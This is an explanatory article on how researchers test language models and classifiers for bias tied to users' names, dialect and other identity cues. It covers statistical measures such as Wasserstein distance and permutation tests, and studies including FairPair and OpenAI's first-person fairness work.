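For each question p and cue c, the researchers calculated the shift from the answer without a cue:

d(c, p) = average answer to p with cue c − average answer to p without a cue

They then correlated the shifts for pairs of cues across all questions. If two cues for Black users had the same effect on every question, the correlation would be 1.

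| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two lists of names for the same race | 0.99 |
| Two collections of earlier conversations | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit statements | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other cues | about 0.7 |
| Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Black and white users, same cue | 0.98 |
| Same race, different kinds of cue | 0.66 |

With names as the cue, the shifts for Black and white users correlated at about 0.99, so a list of Black names agreed with a list of white names about as closely as with another list of Black names. The correlation of 0.99 between name lists therefore doesn't show that names are a reliable signal of race. Most of the shift must come from something all the names share, probably the added line that gives the user's name. PSA has the same problem when any name at all changes a score.

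Random variation also affects these correlations. Every shift is measured from the same no-cue answer, so an unusual no-cue answer moves all the shifts together and makes the cues look more alike. Dialect's correlations are also lowered by extra noise, because each question has only one dialect version, while the result for Black names on each question is an average over 100 names per list. The true gap between dialect and the other cues may therefore be smaller than 0.49 suggests.

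### Conclusions that depend on the cue

Tonneau and colleagues measured bias by dividing the average outcome for Black users by the average for white users, so a ratio of 1 means equal average outcomes. For dialect, they compared against the original questions in standard English.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.993 to 1.077 | 0.983 to 1.025 | 1.001 to 1.075 |
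| Law | 0.959 to 1.024 | 0.950 to 1.000 | 0.984 to 1.063 |
| Salary | 0.999 to 1.018 | 0.994 to 1.015 | 0.920 to 1.006 |

Each entry gives the lowest and highest ratio across the cues. In eight of the nine combinations, at least two cues pointed in opposite directions and had confidence intervals that did not overlap. For gender, the count was also eight of nine. Some of these reversals have little practical importance. For Llama's legal advice, the highest ratio rounds to 1, so the disagreement is effectively between a disadvantage for Black users and no difference. GPT-5.2's legal advice shows a clearer reversal, with ratios ranging from about 4% below equality to about 2% above it.

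The researchers also found that a tester using only one cue would reach a different conclusion from the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Names rarely disagreed with the majority, while dialect disagreed in six of the nine combinations for race. This doesn't show that names are more accurate, because the three name lists were three of the seven or eight cues that formed the majority.

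Other researchers have also found that results depend on which cue signals a person's identity. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, collected 10.5 million responses from seven models, including answers to requests for political writing. A group's average results correlated strongly across six cues, but the differences between groups changed with the cue and were generally larger when the cue was more explicit. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, told models to speak as members of a group and found that a name such as "Ms. Garcia" led to fewer stereotypes than the description "a Hispanic woman".

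### When names show no difference

Names may have weaker effects because models often do not connect them with a group. Tonneau and colleagues gave the three models the same prompts again and asked whether the user was Black, white or of unknown race. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user.

| Cue | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
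| Explicit statement | 99.3% | 99.4% | 65.1% |
| Dialect | 9.7% | 14.5% | 0% |
| First name, depending on the list | 8.6% to 35.6% | 4.7% to 11.2% | 0% |
| Earlier conversation | 0.2% | 0.1% to 1.7% | 0% |

A simple calculation shows what this can do to a test. Suppose a model treats users differently only when it infers their race, and the difference is then Δ. Let q(B) be the share of Black names from which it infers that the user is Black, and q(W) the share of white names from which it does so. The test will measure

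gap = [q(B) − q(W)] × Δ

If Δ is 10 percentage points and q(W) is zero, the list that GPT-5.2 recognised best would show a gap of 3.6 points, and the list it recognised least would show a gap of 0.9. A tester could easily dismiss the smaller gap as noise, even though users whose race the model infers would face the full 10 points.

A model's answers about a user's race may not reflect what influences its advice. OLMo 2 never classified a user as Black on the basis of dialect, yet dialect affected its advice more than any other model's. It recommended salaries 8% lower for questions in African American English than for the same questions in standard English. Most ratios for names were close to 1, so a test with names alone would probably have missed a disadvantage of this size.

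Finding no difference between Black and white names is therefore weak evidence that a model treats Black and white users equally. It supports only the conclusion that those names made little difference on those questions. A tester can learn more by checking how often the model infers the group from each name, and by repeating the test with cues that real users provide. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue separately, because an average could hide a disadvantage that appears only with dialect.

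A difference between names is stronger evidence, but its cause may still be unclear. If a model gives Lakisha worse advice than Emily, it could be responding to the race or class the name suggests, the rarity of the name, or its length in tokens. Whoever fixes the model needs to know which, but Lakisha gets worse advice in any case. If Black users have rare names more often than white users do, a penalty for rare names will also affect Black users more.

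## Measuring generated text instead of a score

A toxicity classifier gives the same comment the same score every time, so a tester can swap the name and compare the two scores. When a language model generates text, it usually picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a cheerful story on one run and a grim one on the next. If Emily gets the cheerful story and Jamal the grim one, the difference may be due to chance. The tester therefore has to collect many texts for each name and compare the two sets. The tester also needs a second tool to rate the texts, often a sentiment classifier, whose ratings may also change with the name.

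### A thousand continuations per prompt

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed an early version of this test in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*. In their first example, GPT-2 continued the prompt "My friend is a baker, and we" 1,000 times, then did the same with "an accountant" in place of "a baker". The texts about the baker were more positive.

For the main experiment they wrote ten sentence openings for each of three subjects.

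| What the tester changes | Number of versions | One of the ten openings |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 10 | "People from <country> are" |
| Occupation | 29 | "Working as a <occupation> is" |
| First name | 34 (17 women's, 17 men's) | "My coworker, <name>, is a" |

This makes 730 prompts. Each model generated 1,000 continuations of up to 50 tokens per prompt, or 730,000 texts per model. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-2 and two models they had trained themselves, one on Wikipedia and a larger one on news articles. GPT-2 showed the largest gaps in most comparisons.

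The countries, which include Iceland and Libya, were chosen from a long list because their texts were the most positive or most negative. The results for countries therefore show how large the gaps can get rather than their typical size.

Three classifiers rated every text from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). One was Google's commercial tool, another was a version of BERT trained to recognise sentiment, and the third only counted words from a list of positive and negative terms. On 100 generated sentences, their scores correlated with human ratings at 0.75, 0.79 and 0.67.

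### The distance between two sets of scores

Each prompt now has a distribution of scores instead of a single score. One way to compare two prompts is to pick a threshold τ, call every text above it positive, and see how much the shares of positive texts differ. The answer depends on the threshold, so Huang and colleagues averaged the difference over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If S and S′ are the scores for the two prompts,

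W₁ = average over τ from 0 to 1 of |P(S > τ) − P(S′ > τ)|

Mathematicians call this the Wasserstein-1 distance. Suppose the texts about one person score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and those about another score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9.

| Threshold | Positive texts, first person | Positive texts, second person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1/3 |
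| 0.3 to 0.4 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1/3 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

The shares differ by 1/3 on three stretches with a total width of 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5, and are equal elsewhere. The average difference is 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.17.

When both lists have the same length, a quicker way to get the same number is to sort each list, pair their scores from lowest to highest, and average the differences. Here the pairs differ by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which again gives 0.17. The shortcut works because each pair adds 1/3 to the difference at exactly the thresholds between its two scores. The distance is therefore the average amount by which scores would have to move to turn one list into the other.

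In this example the distance equals the difference between the two means, because every score in the second list is higher than the one it is paired with. But if one person's texts score 0.5 and 0.5 and another's score 0 and 1, the means are equal and the distance is 0.5. Comparing averages would therefore miss the difference in treatment when a model writes neutrally about one person but swings between praise and abuse for another.

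Huang and colleagues combined the distances in two ways. Their individual fairness measure averages the distance over every pair of versions and every opening. Ten countries make 45 pairs, so with ten openings it averages 450 distances. Their group fairness measure pools all the scores for a group, such as women's names, and takes their distance from the pooled scores of everyone. With two groups of equal size, this is exactly half the distance between the groups, so a value of 0.05 for names means that women's and men's names are 0.10 apart. Opposite effects can cancel in the pooled scores, for example when a model's text is more positive about women after one opening and about men after another.

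### How far apart two samples are by chance

The Wasserstein distance is never negative, and two random samples almost never match exactly, so even two sets of texts from the same prompt will have a distance above zero. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected distance is about 0.14 with 10 texts in each set, 0.06 with 50, and 0.014 with 1,000. Averaging over many pairs of names doesn't remove this excess, because every pair contributes a positive amount.

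The distance between GPT-2's texts about bakers and its texts about accountants was 0.13, far more than chance would produce with 1,000 texts per occupation. With only ten texts per occupation, chance alone could explain the same distance.

The remedy is to measure how much texts vary when the name stays the same. Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick (2024) built this baseline into a test called *FairPair*. They had six models continue sentences about John or Jane, such as "John is a man working as a counselor", many times each. Let B be the average difference between a text that began with John and one that began with Jane, and let V be the average difference between two texts that began with the same name. Their measure is

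F = B² / (V(John) × V(Jane))

A value of 1 means that changing the name made no more difference than running the same prompt again. The table gives results for sentiment, with all differences multiplied by 100.

| Model | Two texts about John | Two texts about Jane | One about each | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 24.0 | 23.1 | 23.5 | 1.00 |
| LLaMA 13B | 19.0 | 19.4 | 19.3 | 1.01 |
| InstructGPT | 16.3 | 20.8 | 19.2 | 1.09 |

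GPT-2 XL's texts about John and Jane differ more than those of the other two models, but no more than its texts about John differ from one another. Without this baseline, GPT-2 XL would look the most biased of the three. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, has the smallest raw difference but the largest relative to its baseline, partly because the sentiment of its texts about Jane varied more.

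Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues report statistically significant differences for every model except the smallest GPT-2, even where F rounds to 1.00. With enough texts, even differences this small reach significance.

A permutation test gives the probability of such a difference by chance without assuming anything about the shape of the distributions. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) describe one for language models in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. The tester collects k texts from each of two prompts and calculates how far apart the two sets are. Then the tester mixes all 2k texts, deals them at random into two new sets of k, and calculates the distance again. If the name has no effect, the original split is just another random deal. After R such deals,

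p = (1 + number of deals with a distance at least as large as the original) / (1 + R)

If 9 of 999 random regroupings of the texts give a distance at least as large as the original, p is 0.01. The test reuses existing texts, which helps when each new text costs money. Rauba and colleagues measure how similar the texts are in meaning, but the same procedure works with sentiment scores. With either measure, a high p-value means only that there was no clear difference on that measure, which doesn't show that the texts are alike.

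Sentiment in particular can miss many differences in content. In the *FairPair* experiment, the phrases more common in texts about John included "debugging" and "sell stocks", while those for Jane included "husband", "hobbies" and "caring". All of these can appear in equally positive texts. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares what the texts assert. To compare two answers, a language model splits each into separate claims and checks which claims the other answer supports. The share of supported claims, counted in both directions, is the similarity of the two answers. If answers for women's names resemble one another more than they resemble answers for men's names, the name has probably affected the content.

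To check the method, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of very different people, such as a recent graduate and a man with ten years' experience, and generated sets of ten answers for each. They then used the method to judge whether two sets came from the same description or different ones, and it reached 70% agreement. Huang and colleagues' earlier method, which compares sentiment distributions, reached only 61% because most answers were neutral or positive whoever they were for.

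They then applied the method to nine models, using names to signal gender and race. Depending on the model, it flagged 5% to 32% of the prompts for gender and 10% to 37% for race. For GPT-4o, it flagged 14% for gender and 15% for race. The lowest figure, 5% for Claude 3 Sonnet on gender, is what a test at the usual 5% significance level should produce when there is no difference.

The other figures are probably also too high. With ten answers for each group, the method makes 190 comparisons from 20 answers, and its statistical test treats the comparisons as independent even though one unusual answer affects 19 of them. A permutation test that reshuffles the answers themselves would avoid this problem.

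### When the scorer reacts to the name

Generated texts often repeat the name in the prompt, so a classifier used to score them can add its own name bias to the result. The sentiment classifier in the 2019 PSA example rated "I hate Rihanna" as far more negative than "I hate Katy Perry". If a language model expressed the same dislike of both singers, scoring its texts with this classifier would wrongly make the model appear harsher about Rihanna.

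Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues give the example of a generated sentence, published in an earlier study, that called "the white man" bigoted and homophobic. When they replaced every "white" with "black" and changed nothing else, a standard toxicity classifier rated the sentence 14% more likely to be toxic and 43% more likely to be an insult.

Huang and colleagues included the word counter for this reason. Its score is p/(p + n), where p is the number of positive words and n the number of negative ones, or 0.5 if there are neither. It has learned no associations with Libya or Jamal, so neither can change its score. But it is less accurate than the BERT classifier. On a standard set of labelled sentences, it was right 69.6% of the time, compared with 92.7% for BERT. Huang and colleagues found the same overall trends with all three classifiers, so a classifier's reaction to names is unlikely to explain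 their results.

Another solution is to make the names match before scoring. In *FairPair*, GPT-3.5 rewrote every text about John as a text about Jane, changing "he" to "she" where it meant John but leaving references to other men, such as his father, unchanged. Between 97.8% and 99.7% of the rewrites passed automatic checks. The classifier then compared two sets of texts that were both about Jane, which removed the direct effect of the name and left the difference in what the model being tested wrote.

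In some tasks, testers can keep names out of the output. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) compares the length and sentiment of 928,568 résumé summaries by GPT-4o-mini, Qwen and other models. Each applicant has eight versions, which differ in the race and gender the name suggests. A check of the summaries found that 99.6% left out the applicant's first name and none contained a surname or a gendered pronoun, so the name itself could rarely affect the sentiment score directly. Keeping names out would also help when a language model scores the output, as in many tests of chatbots.

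### Training a model to close the gap

Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce the differences they had measured. Generating thousands of texts after every training step would have been far too slow, so they worked with the numbers inside the network that determine what it writes next. For a sentence that mentions an accountant, they replaced the word with another occupation and compared the network's internal numbers for the two versions. Training then minimised

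total loss = ordinary language-model loss + λ × difference between the two versions

where λ sets how much the difference counts. In one method, the difference covered the internal numbers as a whole. In the other, it covered only what a small sentiment classifier extracted from them, so that the model could still write about different things for a baker and an accountant as long as the mood was similar. The training sentences came from the original news and Wikipedia text, not from the test's templates.

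Both methods reduced the measured gaps, and a larger λ usually reduced them further. But the continuations also became less relevant to the prompt. The table shows this for the news model and the occupation prompts. A continuation counts as relevant if software that compares meanings rates it as similar enough to the prompt.

| Training | Perplexity | Relevant continuations | Continuations that mention the occupation |
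|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 17.9 | 17.9% | 9.9% |
| Sentiment only, λ = 10 | 17.6 | 14.5% | 6.4% |
| Sentiment only, λ = 1,000 | 17.9 | 8.4% | 2.4% |
| All internal numbers, λ = 1 | 17.6 | 12.8% | 5.6% |
| All internal numbers, λ = 100 | 18.5 | 5.9% | 1.8% |

Perplexity hardly changed, so a developer who checked only perplexity would have missed the damage. At an extreme λ of 1,000, the model wrote nearly identical nonsense about new jobs as a sheriff and as a designer. At the same level of relevance, the sentiment-only method gave smaller gaps, which is a good reason to equalise only the property that should be equal.

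Huang and colleagues also had people rate the sentiment of some texts, with 50 texts for each of four prompts.

| Prompts | Distance before | Distance after sentiment-only training |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a designer, and you" / "You are an accountant, and you" | 0.333 | 0.056 |
| "Libya is" / "Iceland is" | 0.291 | 0.155 |

If the ratings covered a scale from 0 to 1, two samples of 50 from the same distribution would be roughly 0.06 to 0.08 apart. The remaining difference between designers and accountants is therefore no larger than chance would produce, but the difference between Libya and Iceland is probably real. The ratings are good evidence that the improvement isn't just a quirk of the classifiers, but they cover only two pairs of prompts, neither of which involved people's names.

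The invariance assumption is also weaker for countries than for first names, since a civil war in Libya could justify gloomier texts about Libya than about Iceland.

### Guessing the name from the text

A tester can also check whether the text reveals which name was in the prompt, without measuring sentiment. Shwartz and colleagues took texts that models had written after openings such as "Donald is a", removed the name from each, and trained a simple classifier to tell which of two names of the same gender had been in the opening. If the model treated all names alike, the classifier could only guess, and its F1 score would be about 0.5.

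For GPT-2 XL, the average was 0.55, so most names had little detectable effect on the text. But Bernie scored 0.97, Donald 0.92 and Hillary 0.87. Texts about "Bernie" were evidently often about Bernie Sanders, even though the prompt gave no surname. Virginia and Irma were also easy to recognise, probably because one is a state and the other was a hurricane. The test therefore also detects harmless differences.

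Shwartz and colleagues then tested for effects on a task with right answers. They wrote 26 short question-and-answer templates about two people, filled in pairs of names of the same gender, and swapped the names, which should also switch the answer. RoBERTa-large, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about a passage, failed to switch its answer in 9.8% of cases overall and in 34.6% of those involving the name Hillary. After training on a different task, in which many examples used names generically, the same model failed in only 2.5% of cases. The effect of the associations a model learns from web text may therefore vary greatly between applications.

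### Invented nationalities

Summaries offer an even clearer standard, because a summary should not contradict the article. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies that state the person's nationality and replaced only the person's name with that of someone from another country. One biography described Antoine Richard, a former sprinter from France who had won several national titles. After they changed his name to Naoki Tsukahara, a summarisation model wrote that he was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father.

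The study used 400 altered biographies for each pair of countries and measured how many summaries gave the nationality associated with the new name instead of the one stated in the text. Both models, BART and PEGASUS, were trained to summarise on the same collection of news articles.

| Origin of the new name | BART | PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|
| Americas | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| Europe | 13.1% | 1.4% |
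| Asia | 27.1% | 4.6% |

This is much stronger evidence of an error than a shift in sentiment. The article identifies the man as French, so the invariance assumption holds, and counting nationalities doesn't require a classifier whose output might depend on the name. The count may be too low, because it includes only invented nationalities that match the new name.

All the names came from Wikipedia, so BART might have memorized facts about the real Naoki Tsukahara. Ladhak and colleagues repeated the test with names from another source. The rate was 26% for Chinese names and 32% for Vietnamese ones, compared with 4% for German and 2% for French, so memorized facts about particular people can't explain the pattern.

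They traced it instead to associations that the models had learned before being trained to summarise. Asked to complete "[Name] is a citizen of", BART named the right country for 71% of Asian names but only 14% of names from the Americas. Across countries, this accuracy correlated at about 0.8 with the rate of invented nationalities. PEGASUS had weaker associations, and it also copied long stretches of the article, which gave it fewer opportunities to invent details.

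The reason for the stronger associations is less certain. Ladhak and colleagues suggest that BART may have learned a stereotype of Asian people as foreign, or that Korean and Vietnamese names are each associated with a single country while Swahili names are common in several. Their results for Cuba fit the second explanation, since Cuban names almost never led to an invented nationality and many are just as common elsewhere in Latin America. Either way, a summary is more likely to give the wrong nationality for a French person called Jung Lee than for one called Carlos.

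Training BART to summarise by adjusting a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network cut the overall rate from 12.9% to 6.7%, with little loss in summary quality. But names from Asia still had by far the highest rate.

### Older and newer models

GPT-2, BART and the other models in these experiments are far weaker than the ones people use in 2026, so the rates don't describe current systems. Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025) reran the biography test in *AdvSumm*, but again on older models. Their version of BART invented nationalities for 13.4% of Asian names, about half the earlier rate. Flan-T5, a model from 2022, did so for 2.4%. Gupta and colleagues did not test the type of network behind today's chatbots, which they left to future work.

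*NameBERT* (2026) reports a related test of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 1,041 factual questions whose answer is a person's name. GPT-4o answered 33.6% of them correctly, and its accuracy varied considerably between nationalities. The mix of nationalities was largely the same among its wrong answers as among the correct ones, which suggests that it doesn't favour English names when it doesn't know the answer. This is mildly reassuring about the names a model invents, but the test didn't swap names in the questions, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o would still describe a Frenchman called Naoki Tsukahara as French.

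## Chatbots that know the user's name

In PSA, the name belongs to someone mentioned in a comment. A chatbot may also have access to the user's name, which can affect its answers even on subjects unrelated to the name. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI call fairness towards the user "first-person fairness" and contrast it with fairness towards third parties, such as job applicants whom a system ranks. They tested OpenAI's own models on its customers' requests.

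The requests people send to a chatbot look very different from the prompts used to test decisions about third parties. Eloundou and colleagues mixed 18,900 published prompts about decisions such as loan approvals with an equal number of ordinary chats, then had software sort them into two clusters by similarity. The clusters matched the two sources at least 99.7% of the time. Prompts this different may bring out different biases, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

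### From a stored name to a pair of answers

Some chatbots, such as Inflection's Pi, ask for the user's name. ChatGPT can get it from Memory, a feature that stores facts from earlier chats, or from Custom Instructions, a profile the user writes. At the time of the study, ChatGPT had access to the name in about 15% of a user's chats.

Eloundou and colleagues used English requests that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had sent between late 2023 and January 9, 2024. Software had removed personal information from the requests. The researchers used GPT-4o to help list 66 common tasks in nine domains, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. GPT-4o then sorted 11.4 million requests, of which 30.1% fitted one of the tasks. The researchers kept up to 20,000 requests per task and a random sample of 100,000 from all chats, about 1.1 million in total.

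For gender, they chose 15 women's and 15 men's names. Each name had more than 500,000 births in American records since 1960, with over 98% of those births being of one gender. For race, they used 320 names, 40 for each combination of gender and race (Asian, Black, Hispanic or white). They generated answers to each request under two random names from each group. The study covered six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview.

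The researchers replayed only the first message of each chat, because a new name could change the chatbot's first answer, and the user might then have replied differently than in the recorded conversation. This keeps the comparison clean but misses any bias that builds up over a long conversation.

Swapping names also leaves the user's subject and writing style unchanged. If women and men phrase their requests differently and the chatbot responds to the phrasing, the swap will not reveal that effect. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* acknowledges that information other than names probably matters too. For example, Tonneau and colleagues found that dialect sometimes had a larger effect than any name on answers to advice questions.

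The way the software passes the name to the model also matters. For GPT-4o mini, rates of harmful stereotypes were about twice as high when the name came from Memory as when it came from Custom Instructions, although the same tasks had high rates with both. One likely reason is that the Custom Instructions profile came with text saying that it was irrelevant to 99% of requests and that the model should mention it only when a request was directly related.

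### Subtracting coincidence

One user asked for five projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT sometimes suggested education projects and sometimes engineering ones. If Ashley gets education projects and Anthony gets engineering ones, the difference fits a stereotype but could be a coincidence.

Eloundou and colleagues therefore count pairs in both directions. The forward rate is the share of pairs in which the woman's and the man's answers fit a harmful stereotype. The reverse rate is the share in which the answers would fit a harmful stereotype if the woman and the man swapped them. The net rate is the forward rate minus the reverse rate.

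Suppose women and men each get education answers half the time. The chance of education for the woman and engineering for the man is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. The chance of the opposite is also 25%, so the net rate is zero. If women get education answers 60% of the time and men 40%, the first chance rises to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and the second falls to 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%.

| Women who get education | Men who get education | Forward rate | Reverse rate | Net rate |
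|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 36% | 16% | 20 points |
| 90% | 70% | 27% | 7% | 20 points |

The last two rows have the same net rate because the gap between women and men is the same. If p is the share of women who get education and q the share of men, then

net rate = p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q

When there are only two kinds of answer, the net rate is the difference between the two shares. The forward rate alone would make the first row look biased in a quarter of all pairs, although the name has no effect there.

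Coincidence played a small part in the real data, where GPT-4o mini's reverse rate across the 66 tasks was only about a tenth of its forward rate. The results for a single request can still depend on small changes in wording. When Eloundou and colleagues changed "5" to "some" in the ECE request, the difference between the responses to the two names disappeared.

### A judge that doesn't know who got which answer

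People could not read millions of private chats, so GPT-4o judged the answers instead. For each request, it received two answers and decided whether giving the first to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. Its instructions were to choose "neither" for minor differences.

The researchers did not tell the judge who had received which answer, and they replaced the user's name in the answers with a placeholder. In earlier attempts they had told it, and it called nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, often even after they swapped the labels. Because language models tend to favour an answer for its position, the researchers ran each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders.

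The researchers removed refusals and compared refusal rates separately. Sometimes the chatbot declined a request under one name and answered it under another purely by chance, and the judge often called this a stereotype. If a model refuses 1% of requests at random, about 2% of pairs contain exactly one refusal. If the judge called all of these stereotypes, the net rate from 20,000 pairs would have a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, as large as the effects the researchers were trying to measure.

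To check the judge, Eloundou and colleagues had 40 crowd workers rate each pair of answers, using about 50 pairs per comparison from public collections of chats. The table shows how strongly the workers' average ratings correlated with those of GPT-4o and of two judges from other companies.

| Groups compared | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
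| Asian and white | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

Eloundou and colleagues conclude that judges from other companies did not agree with people substantially better than GPT-4o did. That holds for three of the rows, but for Hispanic and white names Llama's correlation was twice as high as GPT-4o's. That row has only 43 pairs, so the advantage may not be reliable.

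The agreement on gender is high, with a correlation of 0.86, but the researchers deliberately chose pairs from across the whole range of the judge's ratings, including the extremes. Most real pairs are rated close to zero. The correlation therefore shows that GPT-4o can distinguish strong stereotypes from weak ones, but not that it can accurately measure a rate of one in a thousand.

Random errors by the judge mostly cancel when the reverse rate is subtracted, but errors that follow the user's gender do not. For example, one user asked for a short biography of "me" as someone who loves books. The version for Kimberly used "her" and the version for James used "he", and both described an avid reader. GPT-4o rated the pair 0.94 on a scale where 1 is a clear harmful stereotype, while the crowd workers' average was 0.10. Some of the measured harm may therefore be pronouns that most users would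 want.

### What the models did

Eloundou and colleagues first looked for differences in answer quality. They had GPT-4o rate GPT-4o mini's answers to 100,000 random requests on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity, using a scale of 1 to 5. Ratings differed by less than 0.1% between women and men and by at most 0.15% between races. None of these differences was statistically significant.

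Harmful gender stereotypes were also rare, with a net rate below 0.1% on random chats for every model. The rate was highest in open-ended tasks, especially writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other five models stayed below 1% on every task.

Rates for race were generally lower than rates for gender, except in travel, where the chatbot tended to match restaurants to the ethnicity of the user's name. The results for race are less certain because the judge agreed with people less closely on race than on gender.

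The researchers also compared women's and men's names within each race and found the most gender stereotyping for white names and the least for Asian names. This may only be because the models could infer gender less often from the Asian names, which include Jin, Lin and Jun.

A smaller experiment replaced names with direct statements, such as "I'm a woman. I live in Canada." Across 12 tasks, the ratings correlated at 0.98 with those for names but were lower, whereas other studies found that explicit cues had larger effects than names. The choice of comparison may explain the discrepancy. This experiment compared the statements with a profile that mentioned only Canada, while the name test compared women with men, so a stereotyped answer to a man could raise the rating only in the name test.

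### Before and after reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a chatbot first to predict text, then on examples of good answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or other models rate highly. Eloundou and colleagues compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, on a random sample of chats and 18 tasks that had shown bias. Harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as common before this stage as after it.

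One request was "What is 44:4". Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini described this as a ratio of adults to infants when the user's name was Melissa, and as something to do with chromosomes and genetic algorithms when it was Anthony. The finished model divided 44 by 4 and gave 11 for both names.

The example suggests one way the training may help. A model that invents an explanation could produce many different ones, and the user's name can influence which one it gives. Once the model reliably gives the right answer, the name has little left to affect. This would explain why stereotypes persist in stories, which have no single right answer. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because other measures applied at the same stage may have contributed.

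### Differences that only show up in thousands of answers

The judge ignores minor differences, but these may still add up. Eloundou and colleagues built a second method to find them and describe them in words:

1. GPT-4o reads seven requests, each with an answer for both groups, and lists differences that occur more than once, in at most six words each. It sees the groups only as "Model A" and "Model B". The researchers repeat this with new samples.
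2. GPT-4o merges duplicates and turns each difference into a question, such as "Which response uses simpler language?"
3. It answers every question for every pair of answers.
4. The researchers keep the differences that are statistically significant, with a stricter standard the more questions they test. They can then have the remaining differences rated for harm.

The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o mini. A value of 50% would mean no difference, and ties count half for each group.

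| Requests | More often for women's names | More often for men's names |
|---|---|---|
| All chats | Simpler language (52.1%) | Additional context (51.4%) |
| Stories | Female pronouns for the main character (52.7%) | Slightly darker tone (51.8%) |
| Performance reviews | "Her" or "she" (51.4%) | More formal tone (52.4%) |
| Debugging code | Simpler language (51.0%) | More technical (50.9%) |

A value of 52.1% means that the share of pairs in which the woman's answer had the simpler language was 4.2 percentage points higher than the share in which the man's did. The differences between Hispanic and white names and between Asian and white names were even smaller, and there were no significant differences between Black and white names.

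Eloundou and colleagues treat these results as a proof of concept, because GPT-4o often reported differences that people did not see. The correlation between its answers and crowd workers' answers about simpler language was only 0.48. For one pair of grammar corrections, it rated the first as certainly simpler, while people leaned towards the second.

The pattern still deserves attention because answers are simpler for women and more technical for men in several unrelated tasks. It is also compatible with the finding of equal quality, since an average score from 1 to 5 may not reflect a slightly shorter explanation, and some readers would prefer one.

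### What an average below 0.1% can hide

A rate of one in a thousand is small for a single user, but it adds up across a service with hundreds of millions of users. If ChatGPT still knew the user's name in 15% of chats, that would be about 150 million chats in every billion. A net rate of 0.1% would then mean about 150,000 stereotyped answers caused by the name. This is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, since the measured rates were below 0.1%.

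The average also mixes tasks where a name can hardly matter with tasks where it often does. If 5% of chats asked for a story, the net rate for stories was 2%, and the rate for everything else was zero, the overall rate would be 0.1%. A parent who asked that model for a hundred bedtime stories could expect about two to be stereotyped because of the name. They would probably not notice, because each user sees only their own answers.

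The net rate also doesn't show who is worse off. One user asked what "RRSO" is, which in medicine stands for an operation that removes the ovaries and fallopian tubes to lower the risk of cancer. With the name Stephanie, the user got this explanation. With the name Robert, the user got a list of guesses that included "Regional Radiation Safety Officer". Both GPT-4o and the crowd workers labeled the difference a harmful gender stereotype. If Robert was asking because his wife had been offered the operation, the stereotype harmed him.

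Opposite effects can cancel out in the net rate, as they do in ScoreSens. Eloundou and colleagues rarely found requests that went against the stereotype, so canceling probably had little effect on their results.

### When a name should affect the answer

People disagree about what a chatbot should infer from a user's name, though few would object to it greeting them by name or putting their name on a form. Eloundou and colleagues give an argument for each side. A name is an unreliable guide to someone's gender or race, which is a reason to ignore what it suggests. But adapting to the likely preferences of people with that name might, on average, give users answers they find more useful. The researchers also note that a low bias score can't be the only goal, because a chatbot that never answered would have no name bias.

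*Presumed cultural identity* (2025), by Pawar, Arora and colleagues, raises the same question about culture by examining how names shape language models' responses. In one simple case, ChatGPT was asked for a restaurant in San Francisco and recommended an Asian fusion restaurant to Quynh and one known for American cuisine to Carole. Crowd workers gave a similar pair of answers, for Quynh and Anne, an average rating of 0.65, so most of them saw a harmful stereotype.

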